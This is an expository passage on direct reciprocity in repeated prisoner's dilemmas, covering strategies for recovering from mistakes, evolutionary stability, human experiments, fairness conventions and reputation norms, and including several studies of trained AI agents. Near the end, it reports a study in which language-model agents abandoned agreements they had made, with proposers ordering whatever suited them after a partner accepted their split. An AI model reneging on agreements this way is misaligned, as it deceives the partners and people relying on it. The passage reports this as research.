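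A single mistake can end steady cooperation between two players using tit-for-tat or two using grim trigger, even though both rules seem to offer both guarantees. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search for deterministic rules that remain both partner and rival strategies. A tiny fraction of the rules based on the previous three rounds qualify. In evolutionary simulations, one of these, CAPRI, displaced other strategies across a wide range of conditions.

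### Whether reciprocity can last in a population

The guarantees so far concern a player whose rule stays fixed. But the mix of rules changes over time if agents copy more successful agents or a developer keeps replacing the worst performers. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone uses it, a small group of mutants using any other strategy would die out. The mutants must do worse than the residents when playing against residents or, if both do equally well there, when playing against mutants.

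Tit-for-tat fails this test because of players who always cooperate. In a population without defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators both earn 20 per game at δ = 0.9, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. A defector earns 3 against tit-for-tat and 30 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 63 per cent of the population, a new defector earns more than the others' 20, and defection spreads.

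Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one without randomisation, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as *Tit for Tattling* (2022) recounts. For any such strategy, there are mutants that behave exactly like the residents until a second kind of mutant appears, and then do better than the residents. In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen argue that every equilibrium of the game has some sequence of mutants that can destabilise it.

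That includes the equilibrium in which everyone defects. Suppose some players in a population of defectors use suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection. They never meet a cooperator, so they behave like everyone else and can spread by chance. Ordinary tit-for-tat players lose 1 against a permanent defector but earn 8.95 against a suspicious player, so ordinary tit-for-tat becomes advantageous once suspicious players reach about a tenth of the population. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, describe cooperation as coming and going in cycles. On this view, the practical question is how long the cooperative periods last. Large populations and stable relationships favour partner strategies, while small populations and short games favour rivals.

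One reply is that real players make mistakes. Mutants can drift in only if they act differently from the residents in states that never occur, and mistakes make those states occur. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 3 and so keeps defecting, and the cooperator loses 1 per round until another mistake happens. Two win-stay lose-shift players would instead return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Unconditional cooperators therefore do worse than the residents and no longer spread freely.

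Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can make a rule evolutionarily stable if it is strictly better than the alternatives in every state. At δ = 0.9, win-stay lose-shift meets this condition, but tit-for-tat does not. The protection against mutants is weak when mistakes are rare, because the mutants' disadvantage is small. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak note that chance can help a mutant take over even when it starts at a disadvantage.

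Another reply is that players may not meet at random. If they meet their own type more often than by chance, defectors face other defectors more often. *Tit for Tattling* cites work by van Veelen and others showing that this can make cooperation stable. In the running example, if a player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise a random member of the population, a rare defector among unconditional cooperators earns 30(1 − r) on average. This is less than the cooperators' 20 when r exceeds 1/3.

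Theorists have also tried penalising players for using complicated rules. Schaefer cites a 1992 study by Binmore and Samuelson in which such penalties led to cooperation, but also a 2002 study by Volij in which permanent defection was the only outcome to survive repeated random shocks.

Unconditional cooperators are not always a weakness in larger groups. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) simulated public goods games with a strategy that about a tenth of people use in experiments. Players using this strategy match the others' contributions up to about half of the maximum, then contribute less as the others contribute more.

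In groups of 12, with a steep rise in benefits around a threshold, these partial exploiters made up about 56 per cent of the population and unconditional cooperators about 23 per cent, and permanent defectors could not take over. Without the partial exploiters, defectors dominated in groups of nine or more. With a sharp threshold, a group of only partial exploiters falls just short of it. Replacing one of them with an unconditional cooperator is enough to reach the threshold, which makes unconditional cooperation worthwhile for that player. In groups of 16, however, defection took over even with partial exploiters, and cooperation fell to about 5 per cent.

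### Partners who can leave

Retaliation only works if the defector stays. If a player can defect, leave and find a new partner who knows nothing about its past, it gets 3 in every round as long as new partners open with cooperation. At δ = 0.9 this is worth 30, compared with 20 for staying and cooperating. With shared reputations, new partners could learn about past defections. Without them, players can make anyone starting a new relationship give up some payoff first.

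Suppose that every new pair defects for k rounds and then cooperates for good. A player who defects later gains T − R at once, but then has to go through the opening phase again with someone else. Cooperation is worth more when

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) > T − R.

A defector faces k rounds of mutual defection, so the earlier thresholds apply. In the running example, one opening round is enough if δ is above 1/2, the same threshold as for win-stay lose-shift. As the opening phase gets longer, the required δ falls towards 1/3, the threshold for grim trigger.

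One opening round lowers the value of a new relationship from 20 to 18 at δ = 0.9, even for players who never intended to defect. A new pair would do better if both skipped the opening, but if every pair did so, players would again lose nothing by leaving.

In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied whether a population would learn such a pattern. In their model, each agent in a very large population follows a fixed sequence of m actions and then repeats the last one forever. Two agents continue until their actions differ, then both return to the start of their sequences. Sequences that earn more than average become more common.

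Always defecting remains an equilibrium, but fewer starting populations lead to it as m grows. With δ = 0.9, m = 7 and the running example's payoffs, at most 12 per cent of possible starting populations end in universal defection. As m grows without limit and δ approaches 1, this share falls to zero.

Populations that learn to cooperate often take longer to start than necessary. Every stable cooperative sequence begins with enough defections to deter later defection, a phase the paper calls hazing. Only one stable sequence has the shortest possible hazing phase followed by permanent cooperation. Many others include extra defections, and agents using them can exploit agents who start cooperating earlier. In simulations with Axelrod's payoffs, the share of starting populations that reached the best sequence fell as m increased.

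Russell and colleagues also let relationships restart by accident. If a pair has to start over with probability ε after a round in which both followed the sequence, the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − ε). In the running example, one opening round still deters defection when ε is below 0.44, and a very long opening phase does so up to 0.63. However, accidental restarts lower payoffs by making pairs repeat the opening, and lengthening the sequence no longer reduces the risk of universal defection to zero.

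## Returning to cooperation after a mistake

Any deployed agent will sometimes defect when its rule calls for cooperation, because of a software fault, a delayed message or leftover exploration. If two players each get one move in a hundred wrong, they go about 50 rounds on average before the first mistake. A pair that then takes hundreds of rounds to recover will spend most of its time not cooperating, however well its rule deters deliberate defection.

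### One mistaken defection, round by round

Suppose two players in the running example have been cooperating and one of them, the offender, defects by mistake. Both use the same rule, and neither makes another mistake. The table lists the offender's action first. The last column shows how much the two players lose from their joint discounted payoff of 40.

| Rule | Mistake | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later | Joint loss |
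|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | 38 |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | 20 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | 5.6 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC | CD | CC | CC | 3.8 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.5 | DC | CC or CD | CC or DC | CC or CD | 3.6 on average |

After one player defects by mistake, grim-trigger players never return to cooperation, and tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

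Under generous tit-for-tat, the lenient rule from the previous section, a player forgives a defection with probability q. In each round after the mistake, exactly one player is responding to a defection. That player forgives it with probability q, which returns both players to CC, so recovery takes 1/q rounds on average.

Contrite tit-for-tat players keep track of who is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against a partner who has it, and regains it by cooperating. Players retaliate only if they are in good standing and their partner is not. The offender therefore cooperates in the next round and does not answer the partner's single retaliation.

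A player that returns to cooperation after a mistake when paired with a copy of itself may not do so with a different partner. After one mistake, a win-stay lose-shift player and a tit-for-tat player cycle through DC, DD and CD without returning to CC. A contrite player paired with a tit-for-tat player can restore cooperation after its own mistakes but not after its partner's.

### Mistakes over a long game

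Two tit-for-tat players are in one of three patterns: steady cooperation, alternating retaliation or steady defection. Only a mistake moves them between patterns. A single mistake during steady cooperation or steady defection leads to alternation. During alternation, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect in each round. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, the pair moves to steady defection. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, the pair moves to steady cooperation. These two mistakes are equally likely.

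If mistakes are rare, the pair therefore spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. The share of cooperative moves is

¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × 0 = ½,

no better than if both players had tossed coins. Making mistakes rarer does not help in the long run, because each pattern lasts longer but the shares stay the same.

*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists the long-run share of cooperation for all 16 deterministic memory-one rules. For grim trigger it is 0, because a pair can return from mutual defection only if both players make a mistake at the same time. The only three rules that reach full cooperation as mistakes become rare are always cooperating, win-stay lose-shift, and cooperating after everything except mutual defection. Pairs using the last rule recover in one round, but a permanent defector can earn 3 per round against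 such a player. Of the three, only win-stay lose-shift can be an equilibrium.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the case for win-stay lose-shift over tit-for-tat in 1993. Frequent mistakes weaken its deterrent, however, since a player who will sometimes end up in DD anyway has less cooperation to lose. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the threshold from the section on payoffs becomes

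δ ≥ c/((b − c)(1 − 2ε)²).

In the running example, it rises from 0.5 without mistakes to 0.62 at a mistake rate of 5 per cent and 0.89 at 12.5 per cent.

Win-stay lose-shift also depends on both players moving at the same time. When players take turns and make mistakes, every stable cooperative memory-one rule requires them to randomise after mutual defection, according to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*. The right probability depends on the payoffs and the mistake rate, and none of these rules is evolutionarily stable. Many software agents respond to each other in turn, so their designers can't simply reuse win-stay lose-shift.

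### How much to forgive

Raising q, the probability that a generous tit-for-tat player cooperates after the partner defects, restores cooperation faster but also makes punishment for defecting less likely. Because the player's next move depends only on the partner's last move, we need to rule out only two ways of exploiting the player when the partner cares about long-run average payoffs.

The partner could always defect. It then averages qT + (1 − q)P, which is no more than R if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P). Or it could defect and then cooperate through whatever retaliation follows. It gains T − R in the first round and, with probability 1 − q, loses R − S in the second. This doesn't pay if q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). The most a player can safely forgive is therefore

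q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

In the running example, both expressions equal 2/3, or 1 − c/b. With Axelrod's payoffs, they equal 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3, and a partner who occasionally defects is a greater danger than one who always defects.

How much two such players cooperate depends on how often they make mistakes and how readily they forgive. Let f = q + ε(1 − 2q) be the chance that a player cooperates after a defection, mistakes included. The pair's cooperation rate is then f/(f + ε). The table assumes a mistake rate of 1 per cent in this column and no mistakes in the others.

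| q | Mean rounds to recover | Cooperation rate | Permanent defector's average | User's average against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | No recovery | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 91.5% | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 97.1% | 1 | −0.33 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 98.5% | 2 | −0.67 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 1 | 99.0% | 3 | −1 |

A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. Raising q from 1/3 to 2/3 adds 1.4 percentage points of cooperation and doubles what the user loses to a permanent defector. Unless mistakes are very common, a designer who is unsure about future partners has little reason to go near the limit. Two win-stay lose-shift players also cooperate 97.1 per cent of the time at this mistake rate, but a permanent defector gets 1.5 per round against one of them, more than against a generous player with q = 1/3.

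Evolving populations also mostly stay within the limit. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* reports simulations with b/c at 3 and at 10. Players ended up either almost always defecting, or cooperating after cooperation and forgiving defection with a probability usually below 1 − c/b. When players had limited memory of payoffs, most forgave less than half the time, whatever the benefit.

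### Punishment that the offender accepts

Punishment causes trouble between tit-for-tat players because the offender retaliates. In 1988 the economist Dilip Abreu described a scheme called a simple penal code that avoids this. It consists of a normal pattern of play and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a player departs from the current path, even during a punishment, that player's punishment starts. An offender who refuses to accept punishment therefore restarts it, and a player who refuses to carry it out is punished next. Abreu proved that such a code can sustain any pattern of play that pure strategies can sustain in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

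In the running example, one round of punishment is enough. The offender cooperates while the partner defects, and then both return to CC. At δ = 0.9:

- An offender who accepts gets −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. One who defects instead gets 0 and faces the same punishment again, for a total of 0.9 × 17 = 15.3.
- A punisher who goes through with it gets 3 + 18 = 21. One who cooperates instead gets 2 and is then punished, for a total of 17.3.
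- A player who deliberately defects from CC gets 3 + 15.3 = 18.3, less than the 20 from cooperating.

All three comparisons give this result for any δ above 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. The pair can therefore return to cooperation after one round of punishment without being more patient than permanent punishment requires.

Contrite tit-for-tat is nearly the same code. It has no penalty for failing to punish and doesn't need one, because a player gets 21 by retaliating and 20 by letting the offender off. Against a permanent defector, a contrite player loses 1 once and then defects for good. A contrite player therefore avoids the trade-off that generous players face, but must keep track of standing.

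Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the two approaches in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulated populations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to mistakes. When they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

Contrition works only if both players agree about who did what. If a player cooperates but its partner sees a defection, the partner retaliates. The first player thinks this is unprovoked and retaliates in turn, and the two then alternate like tit-for-tat players. Generous players recover from a misreading just as they do from a mistaken move, and a win-stay lose-shift pair needs only one more round than it does after a mistaken move. A designer considering contrition therefore needs to know whether errors will occur in acting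 or in observing.

### Rules with longer memory

Where one round of mutual defection is too weak a deterrent, players need to punish for longer, which requires a longer memory. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, for example, deterring a player who doesn't discount the future takes at least five rounds of mutual defection. But there are 65,536 deterministic rules that use the last two rounds and about 18 billion billion that use the last three, so researchers have mostly looked for simple families of rules or used computer searches.

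**All-or-none strategies.** A player using the all-or-none strategy with memory K cooperates only if, in each of the last K rounds, all players chose the same action. With two players and K = 1, this is win-stay lose-shift. After a mistake, everyone defects for K rounds and then cooperates again. A larger K therefore makes the punishment longer but also delays the return to cooperation. At a mistake rate of 1 per cent, the cooperation rate falls from 97.1 per cent for K = 1 to 89.7 per cent for K = 5.

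*Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) analysed these strategies for any memory length and group size. It found that each setting has a best length and that other lengths quickly become less common in the population. Players must also use the same K. If one player needs one matching round and the other needs two, the first cooperates while the second is still defecting, so the count starts again and they never reach CC unless there is another mistake.

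**Cumulative reciprocity**, proposed by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, keeps a running balance of defections instead of a list of recent rounds. A player cooperates unless the partner's total number of defections exceeds its own by more than a fixed allowance. Most isolated mistakes therefore provoke no retaliation, and mistakes by the two players cancel out. If a mistake takes the balance past the allowance, one retaliation brings it back. A permanent defector can exploit the player only a limited number of times, because the balance then stays past the allowance. In an experiment, the rule predicted human behaviour better than several classical strategies. Like tit-for-tat, it has the weakness that unconditional cooperators can spread by chance and allow defectors to invade.

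In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a counter that starts at 0. Below a threshold θ\*, the counter rises by one when the players choose the same action and falls by one, but never below 0, when they choose different actions. A player cooperates only when the counter is at θ\*. It stays there as long as the players' actions match and resets to 0 if they differ.

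Two such players defect together for θ\* rounds at the start of the game and again after a mistake. A permanent defector gets b from such a player once every θ\* + 1 rounds. This is no better than steady cooperation if b/(θ\* + 1) ≤ b − c, or

θ\* ≥ c/(b − c),

which is the condition Zhang and colleagues derive for an equilibrium. In the running example a threshold of 1 is enough, and apart from its opening the rule is then win-stay lose-shift.

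The counter makes a difference at higher thresholds, where a further mistake during recovery sets the players back by one step, while all-or-none players have to start again. Players with different thresholds can often synchronise too. With thresholds of 2 and 3, the first player cooperates one round too early after a mistake and loses 1, but at the next attempt both reach their thresholds together. Players with thresholds of 1 and 2 instead repeat the same failed attempt until another mistake breaks the cycle.

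Zhang and colleagues tested coordinated reciprocity in simulated populations. With b/c = 1.2, where no memory-one or memory-two rule can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, cooperation was low among all 65,536 deterministic memory-two rules and rose sharply once they added coordinated reciprocity with a threshold of at least 8. The rule also outperformed over 200 strategies from a public library when b was at least 1.4 and 1 per cent of moves went wrong. Cumulative reciprocity beat it slightly when only those two rules competed, but lost once unconditional cooperators joined them. Among 50 versions with thresholds from 1 to 50, a moderate threshold was the most common, since a low one deters too little and a high one makes players lose more payoff during recovery.

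In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Q-learners with a two-round memory against each other and against classic strategies. The games had 20 rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs, and the learners sought both a high payoff and an advantage over their partners. They learned tit-for-tat with two exceptions. They forgive a defection in the first round if they cooperated themselves, and they cooperate after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection.

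In an evolving population that started with 15 other strategies, this rule took over and raised the average payoff from 2.900 to 2.938 per round, out of a possible 3. It still dominated when 1 per cent of moves went wrong, but at 5 per cent it shared the population with generous tit-for-tat.

These results overstate how well the rule copes with mistakes, because most 20-round games with a mistake rate of 1 per cent contain none. A pair makes 0.4 mistakes per game on average. The rule's full table of responses appears in the supplement to *Exploring Dominant Strategies in Evolutionary Games*, an earlier version of the work. If one of two players using that table defects by mistake in the middle of a game, they alternate between CD and DC, as tit-for-tat players do. A second mistake always brings them back to cooperation, either immediately or after two rounds of mutual defection. In a long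 game with rare mistakes, they therefore cooperate three quarters of the time, compared with half for tit-for-tat players, but much less often than win-stay lose-shift players.

There are 4.3 trillion memory-three rules that are friendly rivals (both partner and rival strategies) and also stop unconditional cooperators from spreading. After a mistake, 21 per cent of them recover in the same way as contrite tit-for-tat, with one retaliation followed by mutual cooperation. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports that this is the shortest recovery available to such rules and that it requires a memory of at least three rounds. Remembering three rounds lets the players work out who defected first without keeping a separate record of standing.

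Another approach is to estimate what the partner intended. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) presents an agent that does this. In simulated evolution, the agent sustained cooperation over a wider range of mistake rates than earlier strategies did.

### How people respond to mistakes

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people at Harvard play repeated donation games in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight, and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Players knew the reversal rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw their partner's move only after any reversal. Nobody played more than one game with the same partner.

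In the last four games of each session, people cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when b/c was 1.5, where always defecting is the only equilibrium. At the three higher values, they cooperated in 49, 61 and 59 per cent of rounds. The biggest rise came between 1.5 and 2, even though tit-for-tat is still not risk-dominant at 2. Risk dominance, which helps predict cooperation in games without mistakes, was therefore a much weaker predictor here.

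Two further treatments kept b/c at 4 and lowered the mistake rate:

| | No mistakes | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperated after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were much slower to retaliate when a defection might have been an accident, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. At a mistake rate of one in sixteen, this kept cooperation as high as it was without mistakes.

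Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which mix of 20 candidate strategies best fitted people's choices. Mistakes make strategies easier to tell apart because they lead players into situations that would not otherwise arise. With b/c = 4 and one move in eight going wrong, an estimated 23 per cent of players always defected, 20 per cent used tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and 12 per cent used a version that punishes for two rounds. Another 11 per cent switched to permanent defection only after three consecutive rounds with a defection, and 7 per cent used tit-for-tat.

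The estimates gave no weight to win-stay lose-shift in any of the main treatments, although it is an equilibrium when b/c is 4. Given how the other participants played, it would have earned about 15 per cent less than tit-for-two-tats. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates after mutual defection, which helps when the partner does the same, but many of these partners had stopped cooperating for good. An agent meant to play with people would therefore do better to tolerate a first defection than to use win-stay lose-shift.

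A partner can exploit that patience. In the running example, a partner who defects every second round never triggers retaliation from tit-for-two-tats and averages 2.5, while the patient player averages 0.5. In the experiment, hardly anyone used exploitative strategies, and the best of them would have earned only slightly more than the best cooperative ones at the two highest values of b/c.

Mistakes can also make it safer to tolerate a single defection. One version of grim trigger switches to permanent defection only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Without mistakes, a player can defect once without punishment, so the rule is not an equilibrium. With mistakes, a deliberate defection is risky because an accidental one in the next round would trigger permanent defection. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, at b/c = 4, this risk makes the rule an equilibrium for mistake rates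 between about 3 and 28 per cent.

People who always defected earned about 29 per cent less than tit-for-two-tats would have, yet many kept defecting. At b/c = 4, 16 per cent of participants defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds, so they had little chance to discover that cooperation earned more. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

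## Anchoring to a shared convention

A reciprocal player has to decide what counts as a defection, and its partner may disagree. Suppose that in the running example cooperating costs player 2 twice as much as player 1, so c is 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, while b is 3 for both. If both cooperate in every round, player 1 earns 2 per round and player 2 earns 1. Player 1 thinks this is right because it gives the highest joint payoff. Player 2 thinks they should earn the same. They would each average 1.4 per round if player 1 always cooperated and player 2 cooperated in all but every fifth round.

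At δ = 0.9, either pattern is an equilibrium if both players accept it and threaten to defect forever after any departure. If each enforces its own pattern, cooperation lasts four rounds. Player 2 takes round five off, and player 1 treats this as a defection and stops cooperating. Player 2 cooperates in round six, gets nothing in return, and regards player 1 as the defector. From round seven both defect. The discounted totals are:

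| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow player 1's pattern | 20 | 10 |
| Both follow player 2's pattern | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Each follows its own | 8.0 | 4.2 |

Each player would earn more by giving in than by enforcing its own idea of fairness. A milder punishment would not end the conflict, because player 2 takes another round off five rounds later.

### Lewis's account of convention

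The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in 1969 as solutions to recurring coordination problems, situations in which people can match their actions in several mutually beneficial ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* entry (2007) sets out his definition. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if:

- everyone conforms to it
- everyone expects the others to conform
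- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions
- everyone wants full conformity, provided that all but at most one person conform
- there is an alternative regularity that everyone would want to follow in the same way if the others did.

All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is a standard example of a convention. A driver who expects others to keep right has a reason to do the same and wants everyone else to do so too, although it would work equally well if everyone kept left.

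A convention cannot sustain cooperation in a single round of the donation game, because defecting always gives a player a higher payoff. The economist Robert Sugden argues that tit-for-tat can nevertheless become a convention when the same people play repeatedly. Unlike drivers, who need only a shared expectation about which side of the road to use, players in a dilemma also need a reason not to exploit the expectation they share.

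### Disagreement about what is fair

Companies may train agents separately and deploy them without agreeing on what those agents should consider fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such agents meet. Its simplest example is a game in which two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

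A utilitarian, who maximises the sum of the payoffs, picks Bach, for a total of 5 rather than 4. An egalitarian, who maximises the lower payoff, picks Stravinsky. If one player insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, both get 0 in every round. This can happen even when both players are generous and each insists on the concert that is better for the other, player 1 on Stravinsky and player 2 on Bach.

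Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four repeated games and then paired agents from separate training runs. Two of the games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, players on a grid gain 1 from any coin they collect but lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The other two games were the repeated concert game and an asymmetric Coin Game. In the asymmetric version, the players earn the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. A pair that cared about fairness would sometimes let the player who benefits less take a coin alone.

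One training method was LOLA, in which a learner accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. The other was a form of tit-for-tat for complex games. It trains one policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and another to punish. The agent switches to the punishing policy when its partner departs from the cooperative policy.

In the two games with one obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they used the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they didn't. The table gives the scores of the tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two measures.

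| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts highest total | Player 2 accepts less inequality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The mismatch was disastrous in one direction but harmless in the other, and the donation game at the start of this section suggests why. If player 1 is willing to let player 2 take rounds off, but player 2 never does, neither has anything to punish. The problem arises when one player takes rounds off that the other does not accept. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the agents did punish their partners for some fair-minded moves, which they treated as defections.

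Before punishing, an agent that accepts either measure of welfare also checks whether its partner is merely following another measure on the agent's list. If so, the agent picks again at random from the list instead of punishing. In the worst pairing, making player 2 flexible in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making player 1 flexible raised it to 0.91.

The drawback of flexibility is that a flexible agent ends up following the norm of a partner that accepts only one. In the concert game, a player 1 that only chooses Bach gets a payoff of 4 when its partner is flexible. Designers who expect their agents to meet flexible ones therefore have a reason to build stubborn agents, but two stubborn agents may get nothing. The method also requires agents to know each other's payoffs and to have at least one norm in common. Settling the norm before deployment is safer, if the designers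 can agree on one.

### Public signals

When a game treats the players alike, they can use a coin toss to coordinate. In the symmetric version of the concert game, a player gets 2 at its favourite concert and 1 at the other's favourite, as long as both attend. If each player randomises privately, the equilibrium gives each an average of only 2/3, because they often end up at different concerts. If both let the same public coin toss choose the concert, each averages 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the toss. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann that also describes drivers obeying a traffic light.

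In the asymmetric concert game, a coin toss gives the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. This maximises their product, which is another respectable standard of fairness, so the players would first have to agree that tossing a coin is fair.

No signal can make cooperation worthwhile in a single round of the donation game. In a repeated dilemma, however, a signal can bring players back to cooperation together. Suppose two grim-trigger players agree to return to CC whenever a public signal appears, which happens with probability r before each round. The threat of punishment still deters defection if

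δ(1 − r) ≥ c/b,

so in the running example r can be as high as 0.63. At r = 0.5, the pair spends an average of one round in mutual defection after a mistake. Private coin tosses would not work as well, because a player who returned to cooperation alone would lose 1.

### A stated joint plan

Designers can also give agents the whole plan in words. Kang (2026) tried this in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, using pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model. The copies played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −5. Kang ran 20 games per condition, each lasting at least 200 rounds and then continuing with probability 0.75 after each round.

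Each agent was prompted to expect its partner to follow a cooperative plan. Under the plan, both players cooperate until one exploits the other. The exploited player then defects for three rounds before cooperating again, and the offender does not retaliate. This resembles contrite tit-for-tat with a longer punishment.

Kang compared three ways for agents to choose an action, using the same model and information for each. Some agents named an action directly, with the model's reasoning switched off. Others predicted the partner's next action, then chose their own. A third group inferred which strategy the partner was using, simulated how the game would continue under different strategies of their own, and chose the best one.

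In rounds 190 to 200, the agents that simulated the future cooperated as planned 99.5 per cent of the time, and the other two groups never did. On a looser measure that also counted mutual defection as a success, all three groups scored 100 per cent. To sustain the plan, an agent has to foresee how much defecting will reduce its later payoffs. Predicting only the next move is not enough, because an agent that correctly expects cooperation gets 5 in that round by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

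Kang then withheld the payoffs, so agents had to infer them from noisy rewards. The agents that simulated the future now followed the plan 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for those that predicted one move and 0 per cent for those that named an action directly.

Kang interprets the results as evidence that agents can carry out a plan once they have favourable beliefs about their partner. The results do not show that agents would find such a plan themselves. The score also counts only mutual cooperation late in the game, so we can infer little from it about how the agents would respond to a defection. Under the plan, an offender gets −5 in each round of punishment if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, and as Kang describes it, the punisher forgives after three rounds either way. An offender that looked ahead would therefore defect throughout the punishment. Restarting the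 punishment after each of these defections, as in Abreu's penal codes, would remove this incentive as long as many rounds remained.

Agents that negotiate their own plans often fail to follow them. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of language models bought resources from a common supply for their private projects. The agents could exchange up to five messages each before ordering. If their combined orders exceeded the supply, both got nothing.

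Talking raised the agents' joint reward from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent of the maximum when their goals conflicted most. But in 41.7 per cent of the rounds in which orders exceeded the supply, a language model judging the transcripts found that an agent had abandoned an agreement. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the proposer then ordered whatever was best for itself. At other times the proposer ignored its own proposal and worked out a new order from scratch.

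For one pair of models, Yao and colleagues also revealed both agents' projects from the start. Agents broke agreements in 13.8 per cent of rounds, down only slightly from 14.8 per cent, and the rate at which they repeated an allocation they could have improved rose from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent. Agents also rarely found the convention of taking turns. The larger reward alternated between them over all four rounds in only 2.2 per cent of all games with fixed projects. A designer who relies on a stated plan should therefore check each action against that plan before the agent acts.

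### Norms for judging others

When players change partners, they need a convention for judging how others have treated third parties. The section on payoffs gave the condition δq > c/b, where q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation. That condition applies to image scoring, a norm that gives players a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing, whoever the recipient is.

Image scoring does not distinguish justified punishment from exploitation. Suppose Bob has a bad reputation because he exploited someone, and Ann refuses to help him. Ann now has a bad reputation too. If Carol then refuses to help Ann, Carol also gets a bad reputation, and so on.

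Ann also has little reason to punish Bob. In the running example with q = 1, refusing saves her 1 now but loses her a benefit of 3 in the next round, worth 2.7 today, so she does better by helping him. In general, helping is the better choice whenever δqb > c, regardless of the recipient's reputation. So any incentive strong enough to make players help recipients with good reputations also makes them help recipients with bad ones. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. Geng and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulation of image scoring by making agents always refuse recipients with a bad reputation and letting them learn only how to treat the others.

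The leading eight are norms that fix this by taking both players' reputations into account. The table shows how observers judge a donor who currently has a good reputation.

| Donor's action | Image scoring | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Depends on the norm |

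Ann now keeps her good reputation when she refuses to help Bob, so punishing him leaves her better off by 1. Bob can recover his reputation by helping someone who has a good one. Contrite tit-for-tat players use the same idea of good standing within a single pair.

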